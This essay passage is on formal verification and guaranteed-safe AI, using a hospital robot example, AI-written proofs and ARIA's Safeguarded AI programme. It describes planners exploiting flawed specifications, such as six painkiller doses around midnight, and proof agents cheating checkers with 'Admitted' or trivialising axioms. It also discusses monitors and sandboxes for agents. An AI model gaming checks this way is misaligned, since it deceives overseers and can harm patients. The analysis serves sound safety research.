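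If all three conditions hold, the system never reaches a dangerous state. A shield keeps R2 safe by blocking its worst actions, whereas a barrier function shows that the controller never takes an action that needs blocking.

Suppose R2 starts between 1 and 5 metres from a stairwell, and anything closer than 1 metre counts as dangerous. If d is the distance in metres, the barrier function can be 1 − d. At each step, a small network moves R2 ReLU(0.5d − 0.5) metres towards the stairwell. The new distance is then d − (0.5d − 0.5) = 0.5d + 0.5, which is at least 1 whenever d is at least 1, so R2 never comes closer than 1 metre. If training had produced ReLU(0.6d − 0.5) instead, R2 would move 0.1 metres from a distance of 1 metre and end up at 0.9. A verifier can find this counterexample, and the developers can add it to the training data and try again.

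In harder tasks nobody can guess a suitable barrier function, so developers train a second network to serve as one. They do not have to trust the training, because a barrier function that passes the check is valid however it was produced.

The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind for control tasks whose states consist of two to six numbers. Each problem combined the controller, the certificate and the equations of motion into one network with a few thousand parameters, and the property had to hold for every state within set limits. Three tools solved all 12, proving six certificates correct and finding counterexamples to the other six. The benchmark includes certificates from before and after fine-tuning, so this is not a typical failure rate, but the counterexamples show why a trained certificate needs checking.

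The guarantee applies to the equations of motion used in the check. In a related benchmark for a small drone, the certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system comes to rest. The designers replaced the drone's physics with a small trained network because verification tools handle ReLU units more easily than trigonometry. A proof then shows that the approximate model comes to rest. To conclude the same about the real drone, engineers also need a bound on the approximation error.

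The method does not work for language models, mainly because a certificate needs a description of the state and a rule for how that state changes. For a language model that browses the web and writes to people, the state includes websites, files and what its readers believe, and nobody can write that rule. Certificates can still be useful for a controller that carries out a language model's decisions. If the model chooses R2's destinations and a certified controller drives the wheels, R2 will not fall down the stairs, although it may still deliver a drug to the wrong patient.

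### Replacing the network with code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose letting a network learn a task, extracting what it has learned as ordinary code, and proving that the code, rather than the network, meets its specification. The corridor network is simple enough that a programmer can do this by hand. Its two units compute the absolute value of x, so the programmer can replace them with "return x if x is positive and −x otherwise". Proving that the result stays below 1.5 then takes only school mathematics.

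If R2 runs the new code and the hospital discards the network, nobody has to prove that the code and the network are equivalent. A mistake in the extraction might make R2 steer badly, but the proof would still apply to the code that is running. If the hospital keeps the network and uses the code only to explain it, the proof doesn't cover R2's behaviour until someone shows that the network and the code always agree.

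In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues automated the extraction for small networks trained on 62 algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Their method produced working Python programs for 32 of them. It could find these programs because the tasks have short exact solutions. Writing a sympathetic letter or recognising pain in a face may have no short solution. A faithful translation of a language model into code could be a program with billions of constants, which would be no easier to verify than the network.

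Developers can also skip the extraction and have a language model write the program from a specification. The guarantee is then as good as the specification, and it covers the program rather than the model that wrote it. This is enough for some hospital jobs, such as scheduling doses and planning delivery routes, because their rules fit in a program of reasonable length. The hospital could use a frontier model to write R2's scheduler without deploying the model on the ward. It could not do this for a robot that has to comfort patients by talking to them, because there the hospital wants to use the language model's own abilities.

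### Models that prove each answer

Another approach is to let the network run but require a proof with every answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train a model to prove to a fixed verification program that its output is right. They build on interactive proofs, which Goldwasser helped invent in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover, then accepts or rejects its claim. The verifier must be designed so that any prover, however capable or dishonest, has at most a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

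Their experiments use the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose a model receives 42 and 30 and answers 6. As proof, it supplies the numbers −2 and 3. The verifier makes two checks:

1. 6 divides both 42 and 30, so it is a common divisor.
2. −2 × 42 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 42 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is greater than 6.

If the model had answered 3, the first check would pass but the second never would, because adding multiples of 42 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6. A wrong answer therefore has no proof, and the verifier can reject it without any information about the model's weights.

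The verifier is reliable for every input and every model, but the model's ability to produce acceptable proofs holds only on average, over the kind of inputs it trained on. Users of an ordinary model that is right 99% of the time don't know which answers are wrong, whereas users of a self-proving model can discard any answer that the verifier rejects. The method works for networks of any size, so it avoids the scaling problem of network verification.

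The method needs a verifier for the question. Such verifiers exist for mathematics and for programming tasks with a written specification, but not for questions like "Is this letter kind?" The method also covers only the model's answers, not its other actions. A model that proves every divisor it reports is correct could still submit a false form on a website, unless something else controls its access to the web. For a frontier language model, the guarantee can be very strong for some answers but doesn't cover anything else the model does.

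### When a planner searches for flaws in the check

Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train a self-proving model. It can imitate accepted proofs, or it can receive a reward whenever the verifier accepts its proof. Rewarding acceptance is harmless for common divisors, because only correct answers can pass. But if the check has a flaw, the same reward teaches the model to exploit the flaw. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because once a model is trained to pass the check, passing is weaker evidence that its plan is safe.

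Suppose the hospital means to limit H2 to three doses of painkiller a night, but its specification allows three per calendar day because its records go by date. A planner rewarded for every hour without pain can schedule three doses just before midnight and three just after, giving H2 six doses in quick succession. The verifier correctly proves that this plan meets the specification.

The danger increases with the amount of searching. If one approved plan in a million exploits the flaw, a robot that picks an approved plan at random has a one-in-a-million chance of picking a harmful one. A planner that samples ten million approved plans has a more than 99.99% chance of finding at least one harmful plan. If it then carries out the plan with the highest score, it will choose a harmful one, because six doses relieve more pain than three. The specification and the verifier are the same in both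 cases. A more capable planner doesn't need to sample, since it can work out from the wording of the rule that midnight is a good time to act.

Errors in the world model are just as easy to exploit. If the model assumes that a drug's harm depends only on the number of doses and not on the time between them, a planner has no reason to avoid giving them close together. If the planner also benefits from doing so, it will do it often, and an error that would rarely matter if doses were bunched only by chance will matter often.

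A proof checker cannot catch either error, because both proofs are valid. Song and colleagues use the standard engineering distinction between verification, which means checking that the developers built the system right, and validation, which means checking that they built the right system. The midnight schedule passes verification, and only validation could reveal that the rule about calendar days was not what the hospital wanted.

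Dalrymple and colleagues list the gap between what people specify and what they intend among the main reasons to fear advanced AI. They list separately the possibility that a system fails to adopt even a correct goal, for example because it learns to take control of the mechanism that supplies its rewards. Their framework handles the second problem much better than the first. A verifier checks what a system would do, so even a system with the wrong goals has to satisfy the specification. But if the specification itself is wrong, the verifier will approve dangerous plans that satisfy it.

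One of their replies is to require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, which lets a planner stop at the first plan that passes. In the example above, this lowers the chance of a harmful plan back to about one in a million.

The reply works less well for difficult tasks. Suppose only one candidate plan in a billion meets the target as intended, while one in a million meets it by exploiting a flaw. Then 99.9% of the plans that pass are harmful, and a planner that accepts the first passing plan it finds will nearly always accept a harmful one. This seems to me the most serious weakness of the reply, because people will want powerful AI systems mainly for tasks where the intended kind of solution is hard to find. The requirement also has to cover every objective. If developers add an open-ended score for speed or cost to choose among the approved plans, the incentive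 to search for flaws returns.

Another reply is that the world model should, where feasible, include more possibilities than can really occur. A planner cannot do harm by exploiting dangers that exist only in the model, because they only cause the verifier to reject safe plans. But the planner will tend towards plans that depend on dangers the model omits, because the verifier will rate those plans as safer than they are.

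Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using several specifications at once, since any one may be inadequate. If a second team independently limits H2 to three doses in any 24 hours, the midnight schedule fails that check. But both teams may overlook the same problem. If both rules count doses of a named product, a planner can switch to another brand with the same active ingredient and pass both checks.

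Developers can look for such plans before deploying the planner on a ward. They could run it against the check in a simulation and ask pharmacists to examine the highest-scoring approved plans, since plans that exploit flaws in the check would tend to be among them. They could also borrow the idea behind SoundnessBench and plant plans they know to be harmful, to see whether the specification rejects them. Planted plans test only for dangers that somebody has anticipated, but the pharmacists may find others if they can recognise them.

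## Who writes the proofs, and what cheap proofs changed

Few pharmacists could prove that a robot's software follows a good dosing rule, even though they can spot a bad one. Bringsjord and colleagues expected computers to find most of the proofs and people to help with the hard ones. They recommended Vampire, an automatic prover, and Paradox, a program that looks for counter-models. For code O in the hospital example, Vampire will never find a proof of the best outcome, but Paradox can find the counter-model. The researchers expected to need human help in this example only to show that the robots' obligations are stringent.

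They counted slow reasoning among three threats to their method, because proofs in more expressive logics take longer to find, but they thought it was manageable. They estimated that a robot's ethical code, general ontology and domain formulas would together number no more than four million, and they cited a 2004 study by Friedland and colleagues as evidence that programs could already reason fast enough over sets of about that size. They did not explain how they arrived at four million.

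All four million of these formulas are premises, so they belong to the trusted base. A reader who spent ten seconds on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than five years to read them. The overseers probably could not check that many, even if the provers could process them.

The 2006 method also has the robot search for a proof before each action, which makes the patient wait. Engineers who verify software avoid this delay by proving once, in advance, that a program behaves correctly for every input.

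### Why it does not matter who wrote a proof

Suppose R2's dosing program has a counter that starts the night at 0. When a request for painkiller arrives, the program gives a dose and adds 1 if the counter is below 3, and refuses if the counter is at 3. The hospital wants proof that the counter never exceeds 3, whatever requests arrive.

Such a proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. An AI system might first propose "the counter is at most 2". This is true at the start of the night, but the checker rejects the proof because a request can raise the counter from 2 to 3. The AI system then tries "the counter is at most 3", and the checker accepts the proof. This statement is also true at the start, and it stays true because a request adds 1 only when the counter is below 3.

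The wrong guess did no harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses of language models because "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", since the checker makes them try again. In the similar system described in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an AI agent writes a whole proof for Coq, a proof system now called Rocq. If Coq rejects it, the agent uses the failed step to revise the proof, up to thirty times.

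An agent can still get around the checker. Coq's "Admitted" command makes it accept a statement without proof, and an agent that gets stuck may use it. The agent may also leave out a difficult theorem, or add an axiom that makes the theorem trivial to prove. These tricks are easy to detect. The system just described rejects proofs that use "Admitted" or omit a required theorem. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which used AI agents to verify a small operating system, an automatic job lists every axiom the main theorem depends on. People still have to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, and trust the checker, but they don't have to read the proof.

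### Which checks count as a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues place verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, according to the strength of the assurance they provide. Here is how the levels might apply to R2's dosing program:

| Level | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | A nurse thinks the program looks fine |
| 1 | Improvised tests | An engineer tries a few patients' records |
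| 2 | A standard set of tests | Every hospital uses the same 500 records and can compare results |
| 3 | Test templates with random details | "A patient of *x* kg asks for relief *y* times" |
| 4 | A tool that picks new tests in response to the program's output | A dose comes slightly early, so the tool tries similar records |
| 5 | Level 4, but the tool also looks inside the program | One branch of the code has never run, so the tool looks for a record that triggers it |
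| 6 | Testing that would cover every input if it ran forever | The tool will reach every possible record eventually |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined | The tool starts with suspicious records, such as requests around midnight |
| 8 | Level 7, plus a figure for what the tool has not yet covered | After an hour, 10% of possible records remain |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof | A proof that the counter never exceeds 3 |
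| 10 | Level 9, with a proof that people can read and check | The same proof on half a page |

The researchers want a verifier at Level 8, 9 or 10 for strong guarantees. Their definition also accepts converging estimates, which come from Levels 6 and 7. Level 8 is much weaker than Level 9 because, if 10% of the possible records remain, they may include every record that leads to a fourth dose.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider Level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people only need to understand the checker. This drops the Rensselaer group's 2006 requirement that overseers be able to follow every proof in ordinary English. Someone who reads a short proof that R2 may give H2 the contents of bottle 7 can see that the proof relies on the label, and may decide to check the bottle. In a proof of a million lines, nobody would find that premise by reading. A list of axioms like the one in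 the operating-system project partly solves this problem if somebody reads the list.

### What proofs used to cost

The standard example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs can do. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code, and about 435 lines of verified code per person per year.

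Proof work on seL4 continues as people adapt it to new processors. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on these proofs, announced in August that it had completed the security proofs for AArch64, a widely used type of processor. It had proved in 2024 that the code does what its specification requires, and in 2025 that programs cannot change data without authorisation. The last proof covered confidentiality, which means that programs cannot learn information without authorisation. The three steps took more than two years, even though experts had first verified the kernel on other hardware long before.

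DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested whether such proofs help against real attackers. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), teams of hackers attacked vehicles, including a manned helicopter, that ran verified software. ARIA reports that verified components such as seL4 held up. This is good evidence that proofs can be useful outside mathematics. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

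Even after HACMS, proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that proving even simple properties of software required a great deal of specialised labour, but they expected AI systems to take over much of it.

### AI systems take over the work

AI took over proof writing quickly. At first, AI systems could prove individual steps but not manage a project. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a verification expert reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, completed many complex steps on its own but still needed him as "project manager". *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (February 2026) describes one large proof that AI produced under a user's guidance. It contrasts this with earlier work on smaller theorems, including a 2025 study in which language models proved 38% of a sample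 from a verified file system.

In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* tested two reasoning models on a typical theorem from the seL4 proofs. Both identified its source, but neither could correctly use a proof command that seL4's developers rely on, even after several rounds of error messages.

Half a year later, Anthropic had a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995 in 129 pages. Mathematicians began a joint effort in 2024 to translate the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced in September that Claude had done this in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

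One researcher directed dozens of agents, which produced about 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded once they used Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which and which are ready to work on. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second proof, written without this platform or a researcher's direction. A lead agent and 999 helpers coordinated through an ordinary database and finished in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long. Their task was easier, though, because they started with 47 lemmas from the first proof and with 59 intermediate statements that outlined the argument.

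Axiom Math took on a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and that the result has 43.1 million lines. The agents also exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, but 34 were noteworthy. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes how they had to take a different route around one flawed argument. Experts had relied on these articles for decades, so the checker was useful even where nobody doubted the theorem.

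AI agents verified real software in the same months. In September, they verified xv6, an operating system that universities use for teaching, with a proof of 1.6 million lines. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Those proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or almost 1.5 million per library on average.

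In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified the software that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs establish properties including forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The researchers proved their theorems about the widely used app's existing code, without changing it or writing a version that was easier to verify.

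The number of lines in a proof is a poor measure of its difficulty, as the two Fermat proofs show. Engineers can now verify software they did not design for verification, and verify it again when it changes, which is better evidence that proofs take less work than they used to. Editing a verified kernel may break proofs in many places, and specialists used to spend months repairing them. In the xv6 project, a program continuously rechecks all the proofs and agents repair any that fail.

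### Why mathematics is the easier case

Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so anyone who knows some school mathematics can confirm that the Lean version states the right theorem. Once someone has done so, nobody needs to read the other 13 million lines.

The statement of the classification is much longer because it has to define 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If one definition were wrong, Lean would still accept the proof, but it would be about the wrong list of groups. Mathematicians can compare the definitions with ones they agreed on decades ago. They do not have to check them against anything outside mathematics, because a group is whatever satisfies the definition.

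Software is harder because "Signal is secure" is not a formula. Chaudhuri and colleagues had to decide which attacks to consider and what secrecy means for each. They also had to describe what each processor instruction does. These trusted definitions take up about 26,000 lines, even though processors are relatively easy to describe because people designed them and wrote manuals for them.

A team of 1,000 agents could probably prove in minutes that R2's counter stays at 3 or below. But nobody has a manual for H2, so no number of agents could find out by proof alone whether three doses are safe for her. The fast progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can supply the 2024 framework's verifier, but only weak evidence that it can supply the world model or the safety specification.

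### ARIA's change of plan

The main practical test of guaranteed safe AI is ARIA's £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. The original 2024 plan had three parts. Researchers would first design a language for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would then receive £18 million to develop machine-learning systems that could use this language and to build AI systems behind a gatekeeper. Finally, other teams would use the results in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA hoped that working examples would help build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

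ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand in November 2025, after paying teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. Dalrymple said in an ARIA interview about the decision that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help, and thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant. When he told colleagues this, the agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately.

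His forecast was right about proofs. Within a year, Claude, a general-purpose model, had written the Fermat proof and verified the 123 libraries. The 2024 paper had instead described a prover trained only on mathematics and computer science, which would know little about the outside world and so have little chance to seek power in it.

ARIA moved the money to its tools, which it wants to build for AI agents rather than people. For example, a shared store would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, and would record failed attempts. Agents could work on separate copies and merge their results. Anthropic's agents had similar coordination problems, but 1,000 of them managed with an ordinary database and standard software for sharing code. That suggests that a large proof in mathematics doesn't require special tools, at least when somebody has already divided it into milestones. Models of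 power grids or hospitals, which mix software with physics and chance, may need special tools more.

The applications changed too. ARIA dropped its planned second round of projects in fields such as energy and turned to cybersecurity. It explained that AI progress had refuted the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects the public only from AI systems whose operators use one. If anyone can download a powerful model, an attacker will run it without a gatekeeper.

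Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as the programme's director, and he has become an adviser. In her thesis of May 2026, she adds a political reason for the change, that an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time. So the programme now aims to make society more resilient to unconstrained AI. It runs until the end of 2027.

By December 2026, ARIA was accepting rolling applications from "Blue Teams", which use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate partner then attacks each system, much as in HACMS. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of its previous call. Meanwhile, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had verified widely used software on a large scale, so the programme can no longer contribute much by showing that such verification is possible. Its independent attacks on verified systems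 may be more valuable, since a company that chooses which properties to prove has less reason to look for the ones it left out.

The original goal remains in part. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several theory projects as closed, but work at Oxford on formal certification of AI agents continues. The thesis still covers control systems that contain neural networks, with a monitor and a backup controller.

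### From the AI system to what it writes

Under the 2024 plan, a hospital would have put a gatekeeper between R2 and the ward and asked for proof that R2's actions are acceptable. Under the new plan, it might ask an AI system to write the software for H2's drug pump and prove that the pump never delivers more than three doses a night. The proof holds whether the commands come from R2, a tired nurse or an attacker who has broken into the network. It does not require a model of any of them, because the pump blocks a fourth dose no matter who requests it.

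This goal is far easier to reach because engineers can state the rule exactly, and the pump's code is much smaller than a language model and doesn't change until somebody replaces it. The AI system that wrote the code may be unreliable or even hostile, since the hospital relies on the checker instead. Dalrymple also pointed out in the interview that a proof checker works better than a set of tests for training a model. A model trained on tests can learn to pass them with bad code, whereas a proof has to cover all cases.

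The proof covers only the pump, so the hospital gets a weaker guarantee. R2 can still inject a fourth dose by hand or give H2 the wrong drug. The AI system that writes the pump's software can also cause harm while it works, for example by copying patient records to a public website, even if the finished program and its proof are flawless.

Anthropic guarded against this danger even in pure mathematics. Each of the 1,000 agents in Martin's account worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, without internet access. A second AI system checked every command before it ran, and a monitor reviewed all the agents' actions. These were ordinary safeguards, not proven to work. Lean could guarantee that Fermat's Last Theorem had been proved, but somebody still had to watch the agents proving it. ARIA's thesis accepts a version of this point, listing as an open question how well alignment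 methods will keep working as models improve, and whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable" until 2030.

### Can verified tools compete?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* he objects to the claim that the world could do this instead of building general AI. He thinks this would be uncompetitive, because neither hand-written nor generated programs will outperform machine learning at what it does best. For example, nobody has written a conventional program that comforts a patient as well as a chatbot can. If one company sells only verified programs and another sells general AI, customers will buy general AI for such tasks, and its risks will remain.

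He also doubts that AI can stay a mere tool. Suppose a hospital buys a program that only answers questions. Someone could turn it into an agent just by repeatedly asking it for the robot's best next action and sending each answer to the robot.

The 2024 paper claimed that guaranteed safe AI could feasibly remain competitive with AI that comes without guarantees. ARIA's current plan promises less, so it does not depend on that claim. It assumes that general AI exists and is improving quickly, and uses that AI to write the code and the proofs. The verified software then has to compete only with other software, not with general AI. A verified firewall, for example, has to be about as fast and cheap as an ordinary one. Cheap proofs make this realistic. Kleppmann would even prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code with what he calls its "artisanal bugs".

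The loop is no threat to such a product either, because a firewall lets data through or blocks it, and querying it repeatedly does not turn it into a planner. But the AI system that wrote the firewall is already an agent, and the firewall's proof does nothing to make that agent safe. Hatfield-Dodds is right about this, and the new thesis gives little reason to disagree with him. The programme is now a way to limit the damage general AI can do, and it leaves most of the work of making general AI safe to others.

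Dalrymple's example of the new direction was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once had their own wires now run over the internet. How much damage such a firewall can prevent depends on how attackers get in. Proofs can keep out intruders who exploit programming errors, but someone who phones an employee and talks her into revealing a password can log in even though everything proved about the firewall is still true.

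### Where the trust goes

When proofs were hard to produce, people who wanted verified software worried mainly about getting one at all. According to Ammann's thesis, as proofs multiply, the trusted base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". In the Signal project, the trusted definitions make up about 0.4% of the total. At ten seconds a line, a person could read them in less than two working weeks, compared with the five years needed for the four million formulas of 2006. Ten seconds is optimistic, though, for a line that defines what an attacker can do.

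Engineers can further reduce the part they must trust by using each proof to check the specifications it relies on. The xv6 kernel consists of many functions, each with a small specification, and AI agents wrote many of these specifications. For example, the specification of a function that hands out memory might guarantee a block without guaranteeing that the block is unused. If another function needs an unused block, its proof will fail and the agents will discover the mistake. The xv6 researchers do not fully trust most of their specifications, and they do not need to, because Rocq will reject the main theorem's proof if a small specification is wrong in a way that matters to that theorem.

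The main theorem is different because no further proof depends on it. If it leaves out a property that users care about, the omission won't cause any proof to fail. Agents could verify the pump, its operating system and its processor against the rule of three doses per calendar day, and H2 could still receive six doses around midnight.

Verification can also replace one assumption with another. A proof about a program's source code relies on the compiler, which translates that code into instructions for the processor. Chaudhuri and colleagues avoided having to trust the compiler by verifying the instructions directly, but they then had to trust a formal description of the AArch64 processor. Someone could verify the processor's design against that description, but would then have to trust that the factory built the chip as designed.

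To help people examine what is left, ARIA is funding research on tools that show edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and on monitors that compare a running system with its model. It also wants the people affected by a specification to have a say in which risks are acceptable. None of this will become easier merely because proofs have. An AI agent can write a million lines of proof overnight without anyone having to check its reasoning, but a pharmacist still has to read any rule it drafts about H2's medication.
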